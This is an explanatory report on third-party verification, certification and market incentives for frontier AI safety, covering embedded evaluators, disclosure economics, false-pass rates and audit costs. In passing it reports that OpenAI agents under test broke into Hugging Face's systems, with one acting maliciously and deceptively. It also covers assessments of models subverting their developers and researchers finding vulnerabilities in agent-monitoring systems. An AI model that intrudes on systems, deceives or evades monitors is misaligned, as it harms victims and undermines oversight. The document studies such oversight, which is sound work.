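# Third-party verification and credits for AI safety: price, proof and the path from voluntary to mandatory

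## What is verified, and what is a safety credit?

In third-party verification, an organization checks a claim that it neither made nor relies on. Testing laboratories do this for toasters, and auditors do it for company accounts. In AI safety, the claims come mainly from frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A claim may be about how a system behaves, the safeguards around it, or how the company runs itself.

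A safety credit is a benefit that a developer gets because a claim of this kind passed the check. Some credits could be sold, such as a permit or a unit on a register. Others would help only the developer that earned them, such as a cheaper insurance policy or some protection in court. As of late 2026, checking is uneven and largely on the developers' own terms, and most of the credits are still proposals.

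### One claim, from developer to insurer

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses to help anyone break into the control systems of power stations. Nobody can check this until the developer specifies which version of the model it means, whether the promise covers business customers who use the model through a programming interface (an API), and whether it covers a hostile request split into ten harmless-looking pieces. Once the developer has specified these points, it has a safety claim, which is a statement definite enough for someone else to find false.

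The developer next needs evidence, which its staff usually gather by putting a long series of requests to the model and counting the refusals. An outside assessor may then confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests, asking whether they measure the right thing, and following the reasoning from results to conclusion, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' own industry body. The report says the assessor may instead test robustness with its own methods, including attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. Some outside experts only lend their knowledge to the developer's internal team, which is useful but isn't verification.

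The assessor has to ask separately whether the model could plan the attack at all and whether the version on sale refuses to. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside cyber tests deliberately lower the safeguards to measure the underlying capability, so a successful attack in such a test does not refute the refusal claim. Even when the public app refuses, the model may still be able to plan the attack. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety training often changes a model only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability within reach.

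Even a perfect score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the assessor draws 1,000 hostile requests at random from some pool and the model refuses every one, the true failure rate on that pool could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 divided by the number of trials), or 3,000 failures per million requests. Attackers may succeed more often than that, because they reuse whatever works instead of choosing requests at random. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, made the broader point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the particular settings of the test.

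If the check goes well, the assessor signs an attestation, a statement of what it checked, how, and with what result. A certification is an attestation that the model meets a stated standard, usually for a limited period. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four parties: the applicant wants the certificate, the assessor does the checking, the certifier issues the certificate, and the audience reads it. The assessor and certifier may be the same body. When the applicant and certifier are the same, the result is self-certification, which creates a conflict of interest. For the power-station claim, the harder problem is finding a standard to certify against. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that the field lacked technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so an assessor could attest to many test results without being able to certify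 that the model met a standard.

An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and says frontier audits should draw on deep access to information that the company keeps private. An auditor of the power-station claim would look beyond the model's answers and ask who can switch the safeguard off, for which customers, and what staff do with versions that are never released. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

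Finally, the attestation reaches someone who acts on it, such as an insurer setting a premium. The insurer can lose if the procedure passes a model that fails the criteria or fails one that meets them. A procedure's false-pass rate is the share of unsafe systems it would pass, and an insurer that doesn't know this rate has little idea how much to rely on the attestation.

Some claims fail verification. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing. A poorly supported claim can still be true, so an insurer would want to know whether a claim that failed was false or only lacked support.

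### What outsiders cannot see

A credence attribute is a quality that the buyer cannot judge even after use. A car buyer can judge the colour in the showroom and the fuel consumption after a month, but a bank may run its customer service on a model for a year and learn nothing about how the model responds to someone planning to black out a city. Cihon and colleagues' examples of credence attributes include fairness, the protection of privacy across many settings, and safety against rare threats. They add that these attributes emerge as trends over many observations, so an organised third party can establish them even though a single customer cannot.

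They also describe a category that is harder to verify, the Potemkin attribute, named after the sham villages of Russian legend. No amount of outside observation can reveal such an attribute, so checking it requires inside access. One example is whether the developer tested the system rigorously before release.

The power-station claim contains both. An outsider with enough prompts and money could estimate how often the public model refuses, but could not tell from its answers whether the developer threw away an unfavourable test run or whether anyone reads the alerts from the developer's monitoring system. So the assessor's access determines which parts of a claim it can verify and which it has to take on trust. Publishing everything would not solve this because many of the relevant details, as Brundage and colleagues argue, are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

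Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors gather their own evidence instead of reading the applicant's documents, and keep reassessing. Both recommendations suit AI well because developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Certification can also fail in a way that no amount of access would fix. If a standard requires a model to refuse 99% of a fixed list of requests, a model could meet it honestly while attackers succeed with requests that are not on the list. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling, in which the applicant satisfies the criteria but doing so does not achieve the safety their designers wanted. They distinguish it from symbol-substance decoupling, in which the certificate is wrong about what it describes.

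### Who checks frontier models, and from how close

The field consists mainly of small specialist evaluators and a few government agencies. METR studies what models can do autonomously and how companies argue about the risk. Apollo Research looks for models that scheme against their developers, and SecureBio works on biological threats. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. They do so by agreement with developers, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangements with them as voluntary. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch.

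Large commercial firms are entering the field too. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company it evaluates. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, which makes it harder to call Accenture a third party.

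Brundage and colleagues grade access to a model by how much the assessor can see. With black-box access, the assessor sends inputs and reads outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. White-box access lets the assessor examine the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Access to training data, source code, logs and company documents is a separate category called "outside-the-box". When Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice in December 2025, they found that most evaluators had the same black-box access as an ordinary user, and that early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch.

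In autumn 2026, some outside evaluators gained much closer access to AI companies. In July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Reuters described the terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can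 question in public. SecureBio has a lower tier of access, with a narrow brief and no right to publish without approval.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

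- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are about as well formed as any current safety claims, and the one about internal use is a pure Potemkin attribute. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to lending expertise than to verification.

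Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessing teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

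The critics are right about the promise, since an employee does not need a list of approved colleagues. Whether the access is too limited for verification depends more on the claim being verified. Narrow work can produce real findings. METR reported in October that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents after just three weeks of attacking it. But as thezvi observes, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which an insurer might care about most.

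### The forms a credit can take

Developers already submit to these checks without any formal reward, apparently for the sake of public trust and under political pressure. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that markets could supply a stronger motive through insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. Their reasoning starts from what uncertainty costs a buyer:

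RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes, and λ is the buyer's dislike of risk. For a buyer with a λ of 0.5, a hypothetical investment with an expected return of $10 million and a spread of $8 million is worth $6 million. If a trustworthy attestation halves the spread, the value rises to $8 million, and the developer can try to capture some of the extra $2 million.

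The model has two weak points, both of which Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. First, E(X) counts only the buyer's private return, so it leaves out the people who would lose power in a blackout unless someone adds them. Second, λ changes with the buyer's information. Verification raises what badly informed buyers will pay if they were too timid, but if they were too bold, as in a boom, it makes them more cautious and can lower the price. The equation doesn't show which case describes the AI market.

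The simplest credit is a **price premium**, where customers pay more for the verified product or choose it over a rival. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to gain this advantage, because at present a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. This works for consumer goods, where companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products because people avoid untested ones, but it remains a prediction for frontier models.

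An **insurance discount** is slightly closer to existing practice. Cyber insurers already reduce premiums for clients with good security and turn away clients without it, and Tomei and colleagues counted several commercial AI insurance ventures under way in 2025. Other insurers have excluded AI-related harms altogether. Cheaper insurance for verified models was still a proposal in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues pointed to a recent underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company that would let insurers offer better terms based on audit status. Two of their co-authors work at that company.

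**Legal protection** could mean two things. An audit report might serve as evidence in court that a company took reasonable care, which needs no new law but depends on the judge. A safe harbour would go further by reducing the liability of a company that meets stated conditions. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues recommend are different, because they would protect good-faith researchers and auditors rather than the developer.

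**Procurement preference** means that a large buyer favours verified suppliers or accepts no others. The US Department of Defense does this for cybersecurity through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which sets tiered requirements and makes verification compulsory. Tomei and colleagues treat it as a pattern for AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to write frontier audits into their purchasing rules, but at the start of 2026 this too was still a recommendation.

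A **permit discount** would be possible if a government charged developers for the right to train or release a powerful model, or capped the number of such rights. It could then require less of developers with verified safeguards. None of the eight recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes this. The closest equivalent in the certification literature is probably the tax credit, which Cihon and colleagues mention as a way for governments to encourage voluntary schemes.

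A **tradable unit** needs the most rigorous verification, because a company that did nothing to earn the unit could buy it and use it. None of the 2026 arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI issues such units. They produce reports about one company's models and practices, and a rival can't use a report on Anthropic's safeguards as proof of its own. Tomei and colleagues don't include a tradable safety credit among their four mechanisms either. Their closest mechanism is the catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. They suggest that large AI incidents might one day create a market for such bonds, but the bonds transfer the risk of a disaster and don't reward a developer for passing a check.

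## What makes a safety certificate worth paying for?

A certificate is worth paying for only if it could change someone's decision. A bank that would buy a model, or refuse it, whatever the assessor found gains nothing from the certificate. Economists have studied cases where the findings would matter since 1970, when George Akerlof published an article about "lemons", used cars with faults that only the seller knows about.

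### How careless sellers drive out careful ones

Suppose customers value a careful developer's model at 100 and a careless developer's model at 40, but can't tell the two apart. The careful model costs 70 to supply and the careless one costs 30. If half the models on the market are careless, customers will pay up to 70, the average value, so careful developers just break even. If the careless share rises to 60%, customers will pay only 64. Careful developers now lose 6 on every sale, so they leave, and the price drops to 40 once customers realise who is left. A customer and a careful developer would both have accepted a price of 85, but the sale never happens because the developer can't prove which kind of model it is selling.

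*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that in markets where AI agents trade services, rigorous safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so agents without them can undercut it. The paper suggests that whoever designs such a market should introduce safety certifications as assets that command a price premium.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that AI companies already have this problem. A company that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing can't charge more for its product, they say, because its rivals make the same claims in their marketing. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI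 risk as good. The survey is small, and it records what investors believe rather than what they pay for. Akerlof's spiral predicts that careful developers will leave the market, but neither group shows this happening.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, an experiment on how buyers behave, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each case, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy badge on every good system and on one lemon in three.

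The badge raised earnings substantially when 30% or 60% of the systems were lemons. It made no significant difference when 90% were lemons, because each pool of ten then held four systems with badges, three of them lemons. The experiment fixed the price and had no real sellers, so it could not test whether good sellers would leave the market.

### Why silence doesn't give bad sellers away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out the unravelling argument, which gives a reason to think that the lemons problem should solve itself. Suppose five developers have models worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and each can prove its model's value at no cost. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60. The developer with the best model therefore proves its value and gets 100. The other four now average 50, so the developer at 80 does the same. The remaining three average 40, so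 the developer at 60 proves its value, and the last two then average 30, so the developer at 40 does too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers correctly infer from its silence that its model is worth little.

If AI safety worked like this, it would need no credits or laws. Developers would volunteer for testing, and customers would distrust any that didn't. But the argument holds only if proof costs nothing and buyers know that the seller is informed, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains.

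If the values of developers' models are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and proof costs 10, a developer whose model is worth t earns t − 10 by proving it. If everyone below t stays silent, a silent developer earns the average of that group, t/2. The two are equal when t = 20, so the bottom fifth of developers stay silent. In general, the cut-off is twice the cost. At a cost of 30 the bottom 60% stay silent, and at 50 or more nobody proves anything. When proof costs this much, a silent developer's model could be worth almost any amount in the range, so buyers can't mark it down much for the silence.

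A cost has this effect only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing, as *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out. If the worst model is worth 0 and the next worst 40, a charge of 10 still leaves only the worst model's developer silent.

Disclosing weaknesses may cost AI developers more than the assessor's fee. A developer that documents its system's weaknesses shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where to find them, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe, and a known but unfixed risk can do more damage in court than one the company never wrote down. A competitor that says little avoids these problems. Disclosure is therefore riskiest for the developers that look hardest for problems, and the unravelling argument depends on those developers disclosing first.

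The condition about informed sellers is also doubtful. If buyers think a developer may never have tested for some danger, they could attribute its silence to ignorance. The developer may also have commissioned a test and suppressed the result. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) analyses an arrangement that allows this, in which a seller hires a certifier and keeps the right to block publication. Anthropic could suppress a result from SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's approval to publish, more easily than one from METR.

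If a test is imprecise, every developer may take it and buyers still won't know which models are good. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) finds that sellers may want such a test more than a precise one. In its model, investors receive only a noisy version of what a company discloses. A mediocre company that discloses has a fair chance of passing for a better one, while investors take a silent company for one of the worst. So nearly all companies may disclose even when disclosure is expensive, although at higher costs the model also has a second equilibrium in which far fewer do.

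Many large firms pay for ratings of their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, even though critics call the ratings costly and unreliable. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that firms do this partly because refusing looks bad. The same could happen with AI safety certificates, so wide adoption would be poor evidence that buyers learn much from them.

Evidence from other markets is mixed, roughly as the theory suggests. Erlei and colleagues report in their review that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers towards the cleaner ones. When nutrition labels were voluntary, sellers of healthier food used them and the others often did not. Public report cards in healthcare changed what providers did, but also led some to be choosier about their patients. Most of this evidence concerns products that customers can judge after use, so it is a weaker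 guide to credence attributes such as a model's resistance to a rare attack.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

The discussion so far assumes that the certifier reports what it finds. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, asked what a certifier would reveal if it chose its own disclosure rule to make money.

In a simplified version, values again run evenly from 0 to 100, and a single certifier announces that it will inspect every applicant and certify all of them. Buyers assume that a model without a certificate is worthless, and they value a certified one at the average, 50. Even the developer of a worthless model will pay just under 50 for the certificate, because the model can then sell for 50. So every developer applies, and the certifier collects nearly all the value in the market without giving buyers any information about which models are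 better.

If some models are so bad that they would harm their buyers, certifying them would lower the average quality of certified models, so the certifier earns more by turning them away. Lizzeri shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the surplus.

Competition can change this. Under the monopolist's rule, the developer of a model worth 90 pays almost 50 for a certificate that lets it sell the model at 50. If a second certifier offers to publish exact scores, that developer will switch. The average value of the remaining models then falls, so the next best developer switches too, and this continues until every model's value is revealed. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full revelation, though it need not. His model also assumes that certifiers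 apply the rule they announce, whereas an assessor that depends on its clients for fees has reasons to be lenient.

Pass-or-fail labels are common. Underwriters Laboratory and similar certifiers typically keep exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers report less than they know. Profit can't fully explain this, because the US government does something similar. Its voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives the figures.

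Lizzeri's 1999 model takes quality as given, but an AI developer can make its system safer by spending more. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let the seller choose quality and found that a certifier increases the incentive to provide it, though quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that revealing almost nothing no longer works for a certifier once sellers need a reason to invest. This is a reason to grade AI systems rather than set a single pass mark, because a developer that has cleared the mark gains nothing from further safety work. Papakonstantinou and colleagues already see companies treating minimum compliance as the goal.

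### What one certificate is worth

A certificate's value depends heavily on its false-pass rate. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and a buyer gains 1 from a safe system and loses 4 from an unsafe one. Without a certificate, the expected value of buying is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, so the buyer declines and gets 0.

Now suppose an assessor tests every system and the buyer takes only those that pass. The test passes 95% of safe systems and a share f of unsafe ones. The certificate's value per deal considered is

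V = 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.5 × f × 4 = 0.475 − 2f

as long as this is above zero. If it is below zero, the buyer declines even the certified systems and the certificate is worth nothing.

| False-pass rate | Chance that a certified system is safe | Value of the certificate per deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.475 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.375 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.275 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.075 |
| 23.75% | 80% | 0 |
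| 50% | 66% | 0 |
| 95% | 50% | 0 |

The certificate stops being worth paying for when the false-pass rate reaches about 24%. This buyer needs to be at least 80% sure that a system is safe before buying, because one bad system wipes out the gains from four good ones. At a 24% false-pass rate, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 80%. Above that rate, a pass leaves the buyer less than 80% sure, so the buyer won't pay for the test, even though it remains informative until the rate reaches 95%, where safe and unsafe systems pass equally often.

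The more an unsafe system would cost the buyer, the lower the test's false-pass rate must be for the certificate to be worth paying for. If the loss is 40 instead of 4, the certificate is worthless above a false-pass rate of about 2.4%, and at a loss of 400 the limit is about 0.24%. Yet there are reasons to expect high false-pass rates for some of the most dangerous properties of AI systems.

The false-pass rate also determines how much a developer gains by being safe. At a rate of 10%, buyers will pay up to about 0.52 for a certified system. A safe developer gets the certificate 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, so being safe is worth about 0.45 per deal, which is the most that a developer could profitably spend on it. At a rate of 20% buyers will pay only 0.13, and being safe is worth about 0.10. Doubling the false-pass rate has removed more than three quarters of the incentive.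 (This keeps the mix of safe and unsafe systems at half and half, and lets sellers keep the whole premium.)

Buyers rarely know the false-pass rate. Suppose a buyer thinks it is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The average is 20%, so the certificate is worth 0.075. If the buyer could find out which rate was correct, they would rely on the test at 5% and ignore it at 35%, which raises the expected value to 0.1875, two and a half times as much. Measuring how good the existing tests are could therefore be worth more than running more of them.

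A buyer who is wrong about the rate can end up worse off than with no certificate at all. If the buyer believes a test's rate is 10% when it is actually 40%, they lose an average of 0.325 per deal, compared with nothing in an uncertified market. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) makes this complaint about the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU law, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It argues that AI agents have changed what attackers can do, so products can keep earning the mark after they no longer have the security it certifies. The risk then moves to the buyers least able to see it.

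### Do buyers care?

How much buyers will pay for a certificate depends on how common they believe unsafe systems are. In the example, the buyer knew that half of all systems were unsafe. To a buyer who believes that 99% are safe, buying without a certificate seems worth 0.95, while following even a test that never passes an unsafe system seems worth 0.94, because the test rejects a few safe ones. This buyer will pay nothing for the certificate and, if half the systems really are unsafe, will lose 1.5 per deal. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants without badges overestimated the share of lemons when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and 30 rounds of feedback barely helped.

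Even well-informed buyers may not give the developer enough reason to invest. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers, through lost reputation or a penalty. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates an access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

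c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on, and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carry over to the agency's task, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grow. The parameter b sets the cost of avoidable accidents, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

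The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each one's gain is business taken from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer but the negotiated fees return only part of that benefit to it. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more training, but they have no way to do so when each bargains separately.

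Everyone in this model can see how much the provider has invested, so a perfect certificate would not fix the underinvestment, which comes from how the fees divide the gains. Minimum standards, whether they bind the provider or the agencies, never reduce total safety investment and can raise it. If they are too strict, they cut profits, which may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

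Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so the regulator's audit catches every unsafe system. He also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grow. The results are much more informative about bad advice from chatbots than about an attack on a power station.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that perhaps the most practical objection to certification is that buyers may not care about it. They grant that many purchasing decisions still depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. They propose building the certificate into procurement rules, investors' due diligence, companies' risk processes, insurance pricing and regulation. They cite the precedent of SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, which spread because large corporate buyers began to demand it from suppliers.

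This plan is sensible, but most of the objection still holds. If certification needs procurement rules and regulators to make it matter, then ordinary demand for safety is not paying for it. SOC 2 is also a limited precedent. A company that insists on SOC 2 is protecting itself, because its own and its customers' data are at risk. A company that buys an AI model has the same motive to check that the model won't leak its files, but much less reason to check whether the model would help a stranger attack somebody else.

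### The harm that no buyer pays for

The price that a buyer and a seller agree on, like Tomei and colleagues' formula, leaves out the harm to people who would lose their electricity in an attack. That harm affects the price only if a law, a court or an insurer makes the buyer or seller account for it. Better information doesn't change this, because a buyer who knows exactly how dangerous a model is to strangers can still find it a good purchase.

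If every unsafe system bought in the worked example also does 20 of harm to outsiders, the buyer's sums don't change. At a false-pass rate of 10%, the certificate is still worth 0.275 per deal to the buyer. Counting the harm to outsiders, its value is 0.475 − 0.5 × 0.10 × 24 = −0.725. Without the certificate, this cautious buyer would have bought nothing, and outsiders would not have been harmed by the unsafe systems that passed. The certificate benefits society as a whole only if the false-pass rate is below about 4%, but it benefits the buyer at any rate below about 24%.

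The price of a certificate can also be lower than its value to society. If 90% of systems are safe, buyers go ahead even without a certificate. A test with a false-pass rate of 10% then cuts the expected harm to outsiders from 2 per deal to 0.2. Buyers would pay at most 0.315 for that test, although it is worth another 1.8 to outsiders. So the price can be far too low where people already use AI freely, and too high where the certificate persuades them to start.

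The standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Tomašev and colleagues propose such charges for AI agents whose actions use up shared resources or add to systemic risk, so that the price of an agent's service reflects its full cost to society. In the example, a charge of 20 for each unsafe system would make the buyer as demanding as is best for society, and the buyer would no longer pay for a certificate with a false-pass rate of 10%.

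Making somebody pay for the harm doesn't always mean that more safety spending is best. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers to his measure of welfare and finds two opposite effects. Safer models cause fewer accidents per use, but they are also cheaper to run, so companies use them more, which offsets some of the reduction in accidents. Setting the right charge also requires estimating how likely an unsafe system is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. Tomašev and colleagues admit, when they discuss safety certificates, that it is not always possible to estimate such costs and risks reliably in advance for complex tasks.

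## What do assessments cost, and does it matter who pays?

A test's false-pass rate depends on how much care the assessor takes, and care costs money. Who pays could matter too. Few figures on the cost of AI safety assessments are public. The evidence on who pays is better, though nearly all of it comes from other industries.

### What one investigation used

The most complete cost figures are for an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment, according to the report's opening paragraph, which the research blog beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI also provided the API credits (prepaid use of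 a model) for their analysis, worth about $400,000, for free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Customers would pay that much, so OpenAI's own cost of running the models was probably lower.

METR doesn't bill for its staff's time, so that cost has to be estimated. The planned budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes AI auditing but does no audits, gives a rough rate. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years and had raised $7.5 million of it. The full budget works out at about $464,000 per person per year including overheads, or about $2,000 per working day. At that rate, three people working for six days would cost about $36,000. Even if each spent another month writing the report,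 the total would stay below $160,000.

| Cost of the Hugging Face investigation | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, six days on site | about $36,000 (estimate from AVERI's budget) | METR |
| Computing | about $400,000 at API prices | OpenAI |
| Access: premises, employees' time, risk of leaks | no published figure | OpenAI |

So the company under investigation probably paid for most of it, although the investigators took no fee. OpenAI's contribution also included its own models. Commenters discussing the report on LessWrong pointed out that the team relied heavily on the GPT-5.6 family to read the agents' transcripts, and mostly on a model that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the analysing model had understated this on purpose. The commenters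 could not tell whether OpenAI would have allowed the team to use another company's models.

Some useful assessments cost much less. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. At AVERI's daily rate, that labour would cost about $30,000.

Routine checks on ordinary products should be cheaper still. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it forecast that verifying an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost the supplier between €3,000 and €7,500. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. Prices for other certificates are harder to find. Certifiers usually quote each client separately for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the certification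 of AI agents is too new to have a going rate.

An organisation that can assess frontier models costs millions a year to run. METR, a nonprofit, said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Britain's AISI reports £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. These budgets also pay for research, so dividing them by the number of reports would give a misleading price per assessment.

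Extra money may not buy many more assessments soon. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialist workforce is probably a few hundred people. Kahn says the companies that need auditing often make lucrative offers to the same people.

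To give an assessor access, the developer also has to free up engineers to answer questions and accept some risk that trade secrets leak. The assessor, in turn, becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen its credentials for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR those credits for free. METR's staff didn't notice the theft partly because their normal work uses so much computing.

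A donor also cannot buy access on an assessor's behalf. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the limits developers set on access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. The Hugging Face team originally had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice after the first data proved too limited.

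### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest evidence that the payer matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

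The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians went back to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

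Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every plant that failed its audit had broken the limit, the auditors passed at least 52 of every 59 violators, a false-pass rate of about 88%. The buyer in the earlier example would stop paying for a certificate at a false-pass rate of 24%, so these audits would be of no use to them.

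Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant to be within the limits. The new system cut these false passes by 80%. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same firm would report honestly on a plant under the new system while still understating pollution at a plant under the old one. This makes it hard to blame the old results on poor equipment or training.

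Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties. The audits had this effect only because a regulator with the power to punish read them.

The experiment changed all four features at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the source of the money. A central pool alone might have achieved little if plants had still picked their auditors, because an auditor who wants to be picked again has the same reason to be lenient whichever account the fee comes from.

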